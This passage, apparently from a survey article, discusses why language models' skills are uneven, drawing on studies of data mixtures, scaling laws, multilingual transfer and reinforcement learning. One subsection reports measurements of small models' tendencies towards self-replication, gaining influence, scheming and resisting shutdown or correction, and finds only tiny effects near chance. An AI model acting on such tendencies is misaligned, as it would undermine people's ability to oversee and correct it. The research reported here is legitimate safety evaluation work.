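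Training for longer barely helped. With biographies making up 20% of the training data, a 70-million-parameter model was trained on 512 billion tokens, 16 times the usual amount. It still recalled almost nothing from the biographies, although each one had appeared about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to someone packing a bag of limited size. The model has limited capacity, so it lowers its average loss most by storing whatever reduces the loss most per unit of capacity. While patterns in web text reduce it more than the biographies would, the model stores none of the biographies. A larger model has already stored the most useful patterns in web text, and the remaining ones reduce the loss less, so at some size the biographies become the better use of capacity. Since all the biographies are equally common, they become worth storing at about the same model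 size.

If the loss on web text falls with model size M at an exponent of α, the theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

The quantization model implies the same relationship, because a network with room for n skills learns only the n most frequent, and the frequency of the nth skill is proportional to 1/n^(α+1). To test the formula, Gu and colleagues trained models on 10,000 biographies that appeared at different rates. They measured an exponent of 1.15, compared with the 1.28 predicted from the loss on web text. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. Similarly, in three families of released models, larger models answer questions about less popular Wikipedia subjects.

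In these experiments, the model's capacity constrained learning more than training compute as such. Sixteen times as much compute did not help the small network learn the facts, whereas a larger network learned them from the same mixture. This limits the simplest form of the budget explanation, since more training on a neglected subject may not help if the model lacks the capacity to learn it at that share of the mixture.

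It also means that removing some facts from the training data can increase the number a model learns. Gu and colleagues' 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up 30% of the mixture. When the researchers deleted almost half of the biographies and trained more often on the rest, accuracy measured over the full set rose to about 40%. When they deleted only 37.5%, accuracy was nearly zero. With real Wikipedia biographies, they instead added very short versions of the key facts, which amounted to 30% of the length of the originals. The model then learned 20 times as many facts without the biographies taking a larger share of the mixture.

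Thresholds like these could make a model very uneven, because it could perform well on one subject and fail completely on another that appears only somewhat less often in the training data. Gu and colleagues also found a threshold for calculating the slope of a line between two points, so the effect extends beyond facts. But their biographies all had the same format and almost the same difficulty. Real subjects mix common and rare facts, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the jumps less visible across a whole dataset, even if each fact had its own threshold.

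### Languages as a test of transfer

Languages are useful for measuring transfer because researchers can train a model on exactly equal amounts of two languages and compare it with a model trained on one. *ATLAS* reports 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, including 280 models trained on one language and 240 trained on two. Its main measure compares a model trained half on language A and half on language B with a model trained only on B. If the bilingual model needs twice as many tokens to reach the same loss on B, it has trained on the same amount of B as the other model, so A has neither helped nor harmed and the score is zero. The score is +0.2 if the bilingual model needs only 1.8 times as many tokens, and −0.2 if it needs 2.2 times as many.

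Interference was more common than help, with an average transfer score of −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a writing system and −0.39 for pairs that do not. But related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, while Urdu and Pashto had significant negative transfer with every other language in the comparison. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

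In the resulting scaling law, each token of another language counts as a fraction of a token of the target language, much like transfer in the two-task budget model. The law explained 66% of the variation in loss across new mixtures without terms for particular languages, and 82% with terms for three languages that often appeared alongside the target. A language model's skill in one language therefore depends on both the amount of training text in that language and which other languages share the training budget.

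Adding languages raised the loss on each language already in the mixture, but the increase was smaller in larger models. This fits the idea that languages compete for capacity. A mixture that makes a small model uneven may therefore do less harm in a large one.

*Interference Matrix* (2025) tested 83 languages with encoders, which are networks built to analyse text rather than continue it. It also found that the writing system matters. Unlike in *ATLAS*, where the effects were mostly symmetrical, one language could harm another more than it was harmed in return. Languages with little available text were both more vulnerable to interference and more likely to cause it, so developers cannot assume that adding a neglected language makes a model's performance more even overall.

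### Learning only what the task needs

Tsiokos changed what a network had to predict instead of the proportions of its training data. In the experiment described earlier, his small recurrent networks needed only the total in slot 1 and a hidden mode set by earlier boards to make their predictions. After training, a simple classifier could read the slot 1 total from their internal state almost every time, but it could read the other four totals only 5% to 10% of the time.

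Before training, the same classifier could read all five totals between 24% and 37% of the time, so the totals the task did not need had become harder to read. They had not necessarily disappeared, since a more powerful classifier could still read them about 38% of the time, down from about 60%. When Tsiokos set a different task, in which questions could be about any slot, all five totals became readable 88% to 95% of the time. This supports the view that a network develops the knowledge its objective rewards, although the comparison changed the whole task, not just one part of it.

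The networks were also uneven on the task they had trained for. Their average error was tiny, but on sequences of boards that Tsiokos constructed to cause errors, they predicted almost exactly as if the hidden mode were the opposite of what it was. They most often misjudged boards whose slot 1 total was close to the boundary between two categories. Adding more of these boards to the training data did not reliably fix this, which suggests that missing data was not the whole cause.

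Giving networks the correct totals as input did not guarantee success either. When Tsiokos did this, one of three networks met all his criteria for reliable prediction in one set of experiments, two of three in another, and all three in a third. A model can also have the right information inside it and fail to use it. In another comparison, Tsiokos trained networks to compute the totals as well as predict the next board. Connecting the computed totals to the part of the network that made the prediction cut the number of misjudged boards by a factor of 1.3 to 17, depending on the network and the kind of connection.

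These results support a link between the training objective and uneven knowledge, but they do not establish the mechanism that Shu and Wei propose. Tsiokos did not measure energy shares, and his experiments could not determine whether the direction of the gradient or the size of the parameter change caused the loss of knowledge. The networks had about 40,000 parameters, and he trained only three for each condition. The same pattern may not appear in a language model with millions of times as many parameters.

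### Chess in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Karpathy attributes GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 at chess to chess data that OpenAI added to the pretraining set. If he is right, this is an example of a frontier lab improving a specific skill by changing its data mixture.

OpenAI has confirmed part of this account. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games recorded as lists of moves, and only games with players rated 1,800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. OpenAI had therefore selected chess games by quality, but the paper does not give the number of games or state whether GPT-3.5 had trained on fewer, so it does not confirm that the amount of chess data rose.

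The size of the improvement also depends on which versions one compares. In *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), Mathieu Acher estimated a chess rating of about 1,750 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues text rather than holding a conversation. He found the chat version of GPT-4 much less dependable. Some GPT-3.5 models could therefore already play well, and later training for conversation may have masked skill gained in pretraining.

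GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its chess data, so OpenAI could confirm Karpathy's explanation only by training the same model with and without the games. It has published no such comparison, but the explanation is plausible given how strongly data affects skill in smaller models.

### From small experiments to frontier models

Leading companies keep the training mixtures of their flagship models secret, so outsiders cannot check whether a model had little training data for the skills it is weak at. Developers of open models do publish their proportions. According to *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the first stage of training used 12% code and 3% mathematics for SmolLM3, 7.1% and 3.4% for OLMo3, and 6.1% and 1.3% for Marin.

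Most controlled experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and both the thresholds and the language results show that the effect of a mixture can change with model size. Many also measure only loss. A drop of 0.05 in the loss on mathematical text could mean that the model writes better proofs or only that it predicts the wording better, and Rubin's scheduler shows how widely loss and useful skill can diverge.

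These studies also don't compare the models with people across a broad set of tasks, which measuring jaggedness requires. They show that changing the mixture can change a model's relative strengths, sometimes by a lot. But they can't show how much of the gap between a current model's best and worst skills comes from its mixture, especially since developers then train these models by reinforcement learning, where the choice of rewards can change those relative strengths again.

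## Experiments that add compute and keep the mixture fixed

A developer can also keep the data mixture fixed and train with more compute. If weak subjects then catch up with strong ones, much of the model's unevenness comes from stopping training too early. Otherwise, adding compute alone will not remove the unevenness.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, 85 on each of three datasets: openly licensed and public-domain text (CommonPile), filtered web pages (DCLM Baseline), and web pages mixed with synthetic rewordings (Nemotron-CC). Training budgets ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. At each budget they tried several model sizes, training the larger models on fewer tokens, and they built their scaling laws from the best result at each budget. Within each dataset, a bigger budget therefore means a larger model and more text from the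 same mixture.

### When a gap closes

Suppose the losses on a weak task and a strong task both follow power laws in compute C, with no floor:

L_weak = A_w × C^(−b_w)

L_strong = A_s × C^(−b_s)

Dividing the first by the second gives

L_weak / L_strong = (A_w / A_s) × C^(b_s − b_w)

The ratio of the losses is also a power law, and its exponent is the difference between the two exponents. If the exponents are equal, adding compute doesn't change the ratio. The gap closes only if the weak task has the larger exponent.

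Held and colleagues, for example, measured the Nemotron-CC models' loss on MMLU's exam questions, meaning how badly the models predicted the correct answers. As compute rose a hundredfold, the loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on STEM questions and from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions. These figures imply exponents of 0.098 for STEM and 0.146 for the humanities, so the ratio of humanities loss to STEM loss has an exponent of −0.048. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this ratio by about 0.89, taking it from 1.29 to 1.15 and then to 1.03.

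The same formula predicts that the two losses will be equal at about 2 × 10^20 operations. Beyond that point the STEM loss would be higher, reaching 1.7 times the humanities loss at 10^25 operations. That is hardly believable, but it follows mathematically because two pure power laws with different exponents cross once and then separate.

### Academic subjects

The gaps with STEM narrowed on all three datasets. The table shows the percentage gap in loss at 10^18 and 10^20 operations. The last column is calculated from the humanities gaps, assuming that a 21% gap means the STEM loss is 21% lower than the humanities loss.

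| Training data | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects, such as health and business | Exponent of the humanities-to-STEM ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 29% → 5% or less | 16% → 5% or less | 19% → 5% or less | −0.06 or steeper |
| DCLM Baseline | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → 0% | −0.02 |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% → 4% | 9% → 0% | 8% → 0% | −0.04 |

Held and colleagues conclude that enough compute narrows these gaps whatever the training data. The data still affected how quickly the gaps narrowed. They point out that web pages contain little sound legal or philosophical writing, which would explain why the humanities caught up slowly in models trained on DCLM Baseline. But Nemotron-CC also comes from the web, and the humanities almost caught up in models trained on it.

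Some of the convergence may have little to do with academic knowledge. The prompt showed the model all four options, and the loss measured how well it predicted the full text of the correct one. A model could lower its loss in every subject by learning to copy an option from the prompt, without knowing any more history or physics. MMLU's subject groups are also broad averages over questions in a single format, so they are much more alike than research mathematics and counting mugs.

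### What a floor does

Held and colleagues' formula leaves out the floor. In this invented example, both tasks have an exponent of 0.15 above their floors, but task A has a floor of 1 and task B has none:

| Compute | Loss on A | Loss on B | Ratio (B / A) | Ratio above the floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 3 |

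The model removed the same fraction of the reducible loss on each task, so the ratio between the two reducible losses never changed. Someone who looked only at the first hundredfold increase in compute would still think that B had caught up. A pure power law fitted to all three rows would give exponents of 0.05 for A and 0.15 for B, although the true exponents are equal.

If both tasks have floors, the ratio of their losses eventually settles at the ratio of the floors, whatever the exponents. Such a gap is permanent, but it may reflect unpredictable text rather than a lack of skill. Floors matter less for exam questions than for ordinary prose, because most exam questions have one right answer that a perfect model could predict.

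### Varieties of English

For their second case, Held and colleagues used the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words from each of several countries, and measured how well the models predicted its written texts. American English had the lowest loss of the varieties they plot. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gap with American English changed as follows:

| Variety | Change in the gap, in percentage points | Implied exponent of the ratio |
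|---|---|---|
| Canada | shrank by 0.3 to 0.5 | about −0.002 to −0.001 |
| Singapore | hardly changed | about 0 |
| Nigeria | grew by 0.3 to 0.8 | about 0.001 to 0.003 |
| Sri Lanka | grew by 0.5 to 0.9 | about 0.002 to 0.004 |

The ranges cover the three training datasets. These exponents are much smaller than those for the humanities, but still large enough to change the order of the varieties. On DCLM Baseline, the lines for Canada and Sri Lanka crossed at 3 × 10^19 operations.

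Across ten countries, varieties of English tended to catch up faster with added compute where there were more English-speaking internet users (correlation 0.82 to 0.84). Having ten times as many of these users was associated with a trend that was better by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. The size of the original gap was not clearly related to the number of users.

This looks like an effect of allocation, since a country with more people online presumably supplies more of the training text. But Held and colleagues did not measure each country's share of the data, and ten countries can differ in many other ways. If each variety's loss were a power law in the amount of its own text, with the same exponent for all, a larger share of the data would lower a variety's loss by a constant factor. The ratio between varieties' losses would then stay the same as compute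 grew, so a widening gap needs some further mechanism. One possibility, in line with the quantization model, is that small models learn what all varieties of English share, while larger ones also learn details of the varieties they see most.

This idea is consistent with the effects of model size and data. When Held and colleagues increased model size but not the number of tokens, the gaps shifted much as they had when both grew. When they trained a 40-million-parameter model on more tokens, all the varieties improved together and the relative gaps hardly changed. A model that small may have lacked the capacity to learn the finer differences.

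A difference in floors could also produce trends this weak. As an invented example, suppose American and Sri Lankan English have floors of 0.40 and 0.43. Both start with 0.70 of reducible loss, which falls as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.1. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, the gap between their losses would grow from 2.7% to 3.6%, or about 0.4 points per tenfold increase, even though the model learns both varieties equally fast. For floors to explain the whole pattern, however, English from countries with fewer people online would have to be less predictable, and there is no obvious reason why it would be.

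### Tendencies towards risky behaviour

The third case concerns tendencies rather than skills. Anthropic has published 154 sets of questions that test whether a model favours risky behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. Held and colleagues grouped many of them into five clusters and recorded the average probability that a model assigned to the risky answers. As compute increased, this probability rose for self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication, but stayed flat or fell for scheming and for incorrigibility (resistance to correction or oversight).

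Held and colleagues describe this as a split between risks tied to capability and influence and risks tied to adversarial tendencies. The changes were tiny. The steepest fall they report for those two clusters was 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, an exponent of about −0.003 for a probability near 50%. All the clusters stayed within a few points of 50%, the level expected from random guessing. These small pretrained models showed almost no preference for any answer, so the split is weak evidence about larger models.

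### From loss to test scores

People who use a model care about whether its answers are right, not about its loss. Forecasters usually get from compute to accuracy in two steps. They first fit a scaling law that predicts the loss, and then use an S-shaped curve to convert the loss L into accuracy:

accuracy = chance + (ceiling − chance) / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

Chance is the score from guessing, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and k sets how steep the curve is. Held and colleagues fitted the second step for MMLU on their own models and found that the fit also predicted the accuracy of released models from three other developers.

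Equal falls in loss produce very unequal gains in accuracy on such a curve. Suppose a test has four options per question, so chance accuracy is 25%, and suppose the ceiling is 100%, L₀ = 1 and k = 4. Accuracy is then 26% at a loss of 2.0, 34% at 1.5, 62.5% at 1.0 and 91% at 0.5. Further falls in loss add little accuracy because few wrong answers are left.

The gap in loss can therefore shrink while the gap in accuracy grows. Applying this invented curve to the Nemotron-CC losses gives accuracies of 25.2% on STEM and 25.0% on the humanities at 10^18 operations, and 32.2% and 31.0% at 10^20. The gap in loss shrinks from 0.71 to 0.05, but the gap in accuracy grows from 0.2 points to 1.2. Both scores at 10^18 operations are about what guessing would give, so the difference in loss barely affects them.

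The curve relating loss to score may also differ from task to task. Two tasks with the same loss at every compute budget would then have different scores, and the ability to do one could seem to emerge long after the ability to do the other.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss altogether, because errors in the two steps compound. For a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, they relate accuracy Q directly to compute:

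−log Q = A / C^α

On multiple-choice tests, Q is first rescaled so that guessing scores zero. The formula also gives an S-shaped curve. With α = 0.25, for example, a model that scores 10% would reach 27%, 48%, 66% and 79% with successive tenfold increases in compute.

Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on web text, code and mathematics in fixed proportions, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Formulas fitted to the smaller runs predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times as large with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. When fitting the formulas, they excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance, so the method needs a task on which models have already begun to improve.

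Their formula also assumes that all gaps in accuracy between tasks eventually close, because it sets the ceiling at 100% for every task. They offer a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain wrong or ambiguous answers. Neither version can be used to identify a lasting limit specific to one task unless the scores are already levelling off in the data.

### How often the trends are irregular

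*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement with scale on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse with scale, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

This count overstates how unpredictable the tasks are in one respect, because Lourie and colleagues called a task predictable only if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a clean S-shaped curve counted as irregular. Tasks on which larger models score lower are a more serious problem for the idea that compute evens out abilities, because increasing model size widens the gap on those tasks.

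The same task can also appear to scale predictably in one experiment and irregularly in another. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study and followed a scaling law in the other, though the studies gave the models different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which training dataset seemed better for a task.

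Held and colleagues reply that such discrepancies come largely from how researchers run the tests. When they scored only the letter of the answer on MMLU, compute explained 28% of the variation in loss. When they scored the letter together with the text of the option, it explained 61%, and accuracy barely fell. On nine other tests, the figure ranged from 49% to 92%. Better testing evidently removes only some of the irregularity.

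Another explanation is that the average loss discards too much information. Two models can have the same average loss even if one predicts most tokens fairly well and the other predicts some perfectly and others badly. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast a model's accuracy from the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens and its scores during the first fifth of training. The network's forecasts were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points on 66 tasks. The usual S-shaped curve was off by 3.6 points, even though it used the model's true future loss.

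Much of that improvement seems to come from the early scores. On the harder of two school science tests, the S-shaped curve had an error of 3.2 points, a version of the network that was given only early scores had 1.6, and the full network had 1.4. So a model's early scores on a task predict its later scores on that task better than a general curve based on its loss does. We would expect this if models with similar overall losses had different strengths.

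### Item-response scaling laws

Truong and colleagues look for more stable trends by building a scaling law on item response theory. The law, published in June 2026, has two parts:

ability = a × log C + b

log-odds of a correct answer = d × (ability − difficulty)

Each question has its own difficulty and its own d, which determines how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The predicted score on a benchmark is the average over its questions. Truong and colleagues use the probability that the model gives to the correct option, rather than only whether its answer is right, so they can detect progress before the model starts choosing that option.

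The method needs only 50 questions per benchmark to estimate a new model's ability, once the properties of the questions have been estimated from earlier models. In a test, it used small models to predict which of two data mixtures would give the better billion-parameter model. It did as well as the best conventional method on three benchmarks and better on four, but found no useful trend on the other three.

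Ability estimated from the easier questions in a benchmark also predicted scores on the harder ones with low error. The same method worked from an easier science test to a harder one. So within a benchmark, a single ability and fixed question difficulties can explain much of the difference between a model's scores on easy and hard questions.

Under this formula, the gap in log-odds between two questions with the same d stays constant, as in the theory's simplest form. But if one question has twice the d of another, its log-odds rise twice as fast, so they can start lower and end higher. Under the law, a model never gets worse at a question as its ability rises, so the law can't represent the tasks on which Lourie, Hu and Cho found falling scores.

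The method also needs earlier models' answers to the same questions, so it can't forecast performance on a new benchmark. Truong and colleagues see it as a complement to ordinary scaling laws, which extrapolate to amounts of compute that nobody has tried.

### The distance to frontier models

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) puts the budget of a modern pretraining run at 10^25 operations, 100,000 times the largest budget that Held and colleagues used to fit their laws. Tests of extrapolation cover much smaller increases in compute. The same paper confirmed its own scaling law with a run at 8 times the largest compute it fitted, and Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated up to 6.7 times.

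An error of 0.01 in a ratio's exponent makes the predicted ratio wrong by about 2% after a tenfold increase in compute and by 12% after a 100,000-fold increase. The exponents for the varieties of English are all smaller than 0.01, so an error of that size could reverse their signs.

The floor is an even greater difficulty. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and found clear scaling laws even at this scale, provided researchers tune settings such as the learning rate very thoroughly. The laws extrapolated well over about a factor of ten. But when they repeated the fit with different samples of runs, the estimated floor and the long-range predictions varied wildly. Comparing two tasks at a much larger compute budget therefore largely means comparing their estimated floors, which small runs can't estimate reliably.

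The choice of formula also affects how accurate extrapolations are. In *Skaling* (2026), a new scaling law predicted the loss of 112 high-compute runs from runs that used less compute, with an average error of 0.6%. The Chinchilla formula's error was almost four times as large. An error of 2% is harmless for many purposes, but it is comparable to some of the gaps between varieties of English. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues claim in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) that a more flexible formula extrapolates considerably more accurately. But flexibility does not always help. Krajewski and colleagues compared their simple law with an earlier formula that allows a bend in the curve, and each did better on six of the 12 benchmarks. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that the power-law form may itself be an artefact of fitting formulas that are too inflexible.

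Even a perfect scaling law for a fixed data mixture would explain only part of how frontier models change between generations. Lourie and colleagues rely on the finding that models pretrained on the same data have the same capabilities when they have the same loss, and they warn that this does not hold when the data change. Developers can revise their data from one generation to the next, and they add reinforcement learning on tasks they choose.

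## Reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically

Pretraining can use almost any text, but reinforcement learning needs a way to score every attempt the model makes. A program can compare the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run the model's code against a set of tests. Judging a business plan takes an expert's time, and years may pass before anyone knows whether the plan was good. With the same budget, developers can therefore give a model far more practice at mathematics and code than at business planning.

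Even when answers are easy to check, the model has to succeed some of the time to learn from them. In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the 4 correct attempts more likely and the 12 wrong ones less likely. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

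A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, the chance is only 15%. So if two tasks are equally easy to check, the model gets much more useful training on the one it can already do occasionally. This advantage disappears once the model masters the task. At a success rate of 99%, 85% of the groups of 16 attempts contain no failures, and the model learns nothing from them.

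### The verifiability argument

Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, attributes jaggedness mainly to training's need for results that can be checked automatically. He argues that 1980s computers automated tasks people could specify exactly, such as bookkeeping, while neural networks automate tasks whose results a machine can verify. A model can practise a task if it can start again at will, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each one. Karpathy expects such tasks to improve rapidly, possibly beyond the level of top experts. Other tasks, he argues, have to improve through generalisation or weaker methods such as imitation. His examples of lagging tasks are creative work, strategic work and anything that combines real-world knowledge with common sense.

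Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because models have failed at some tasks that are trivial to check. A one-line program can count the letters in "strawberry", but models famously got this wrong before developers fixed the problem. Karpathy later widened the argument in a talk he published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), describing the pattern as some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". Developers build more training environments (sets of tasks with automatic rewards) for skills that are worth more money. He suspects that many other tasks would be just as easy to check but were never included in training. He also attributes models' improvement at chess to added pretraining data.

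The summary published with the talk turns this into a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

An AI model wrote the summary from the talk and Karpathy's earlier posts, and he read it before publishing, so the formula may not be his own wording. Multiplying the factors implies that a task gets no spike if any one of them is near zero. Economic value probably matters mostly because it attracts developers' attention, in which case the formula counts it twice. A more serious problem is that outsiders can't observe training attention, so they can explain any strong skill after the fact by assuming the developer cared about it.

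One of Karpathy's observations is more useful because it compares two qualities of the same work. He finds that AI-written code often runs correctly but is bloated, repetitive and awkwardly organised. He thinks this is because reinforcement learning rewards working code but has no reward, or no good one, for elegance. Working and elegant code have similar economic value and come from similar data, so the difference in reward is a natural explanation, though the observation is one programmer's impression rather than a measurement.

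Developers can also pay to make a valuable task checkable. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that build training environments. Environments for mathematics and coding came first, but those for office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets, are now a major area of growth.

### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

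Pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. The article estimates that the additional reasoning training for o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. For R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, the estimate is about 20% of pretraining compute, so reinforcement learning would make up about a sixth of that model's total.

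At least one developer has since used more than half of a model's training compute on post-training, the stage after pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) announced a coding model that the company built by scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model. Its post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model had. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor reports that 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL", a broader category than reinforcement learning alone.

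Cursor starts with pretrained models and deliberately makes their abilities uneven by specializing them for one job, so its figures are a poor guide to general-purpose models. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor does this because a model's capacity is finite, and using all of it for software engineering should make the model better at that work and cheaper to run.

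OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published comparable figures for their flagship models of 2026. How they divide reinforcement learning among mathematics, code and other tasks is also unknown, which matters even more for explaining uneven capabilities. Extrapolating from older figures doesn't help much. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, it would rise from 10% of pretraining compute to 100% in less than half a year. Growth would have to slow soon after that, because a stage that uses most of the training compute can grow only about as fast as the total. In a separate article, Epoch AI says that data on scaling reinforcement learning is limited and that its efficiency has probably improved substantially since o1 and o3.

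Reinforcement learning's share of training compute also depends on whether compute is measured in operations or in chip time. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, where they spend much of the time generating text. At the midpoints of these ranges, each operation takes twice as long in reinforcement learning. A run that divided its operations equally between the two stages would therefore spend two thirds of its chip time on reinforcement learning.

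SemiAnalysis, a firm of industry analysts, claims that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that all the gains over 18 months therefore came from post-training. If so, comparing these models comes close to an experiment that holds pretraining fixed and adds reinforcement learning. Epoch AI is less sure that o1 had the same base as GPT-4o. It reports that between GPT-4o and o1's high setting, scores rose from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics and from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In log-odds, the gain in mathematics (2.9) was more than twice the gain in science (1.3). Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering, not from training.

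How much a model gains from reinforcement learning also depends on its pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed compute budget between the two. With small budgets, spending most of the compute on pretraining worked best, because reinforcement learning achieved little on a weak model. The best share for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds the same rise in a simplified model of training, but the best share falls again at larger budgets, and pretraining always gets the largest part. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that lowering the pretraining loss improved the results of later reinforcement learning. Models may therefore gain less from reinforcement learning in subjects that pretraining covered poorly, even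 if the answers are easy to check.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

If practice in mathematics improved every other skill, concentrating on mathematics would do little to make a model uneven. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested this with Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already learned to follow instructions. They trained both by reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained another copy of Qwen on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Each run had 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step, or about 1.6 million attempts in total. They then tested the models on 18 benchmarks, half of which appear here (scores in %):

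| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen, maths | Qwen, maths and code | Gemma before | Gemma, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 (harder contest mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests (programming contests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
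| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

After training on mathematics alone, Qwen improved on 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and got worse on 6, while Gemma improved on 4 and got worse on 10. Their scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14, although both models had trained on the same problems. Whether a skill transfers therefore depends on the model as well as the training data and the task.

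Programming problems made up less than a tenth of Qwen's second training set, but adding them raised its CodeContests score by 6.6 points compared with training on mathematics alone. Its AIME 2024 score rose by 13.1 points, so the code helped with mathematics too. However, AIME has only 30 questions, and another pair of training runs might give a different result.

Reinforcement learning changed the models' relative strengths but barely changed how uneven their scores were. The standard deviation across all 18 benchmarks was 20.6 points for Qwen before training, 20.4 after training on mathematics, and 20.7 after training on mathematics and code. For Gemma, it rose from 22.7 to 22.9. These figures are based on raw percentage scores with no human baseline, so they are not a jaggedness index.

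Imitation had a much larger effect. Cheng and colleagues also trained copies of both models to reproduce 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Qwen's score on AIME 2024 rose to 63.0%, well above its score after reinforcement learning, but its scores fell to 18.8% on LiveCodeBench and 4.1% on ToolUse. The standard deviation of its 18 scores rose to 27.0. Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Both models scored zero on two of the tests, which suggests that they had partly lost the ability to answer in the required format. Even so, the two ways of training on mathematics had very different side effects, so the subject of the training data alone does not determine how uneven a model becomes.

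Huan and colleagues, who assembled the mathematics problems, also found in 2025 that reinforcement learning transfers more broadly than imitation and preserves more of a model's other skills. The Guru project, also in 2025, used reinforcement learning to train models on several domains. Models improved at domains that pretraining had covered well, such as mathematics, code and science, even when trained on other domains, but they needed direct training on less-covered ones, such as logic puzzles and questions about tables. This fits how GRPO works, since there is nothing to reinforce if a model never succeeds at a task. It also supports including data coverage in Karpathy's formula.

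A model's score can fall without the model losing knowledge. In one ToolUse question, the original Qwen made a single correct request for facts about axolotls. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it made the same request but then invented further conversation and repeated the request, so it failed the question. Other losses affect the solution itself. The original Qwen solved one CodeContests problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and code, it never solved the problem because every program it wrote was too slow.

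### How one strategy can help and harm

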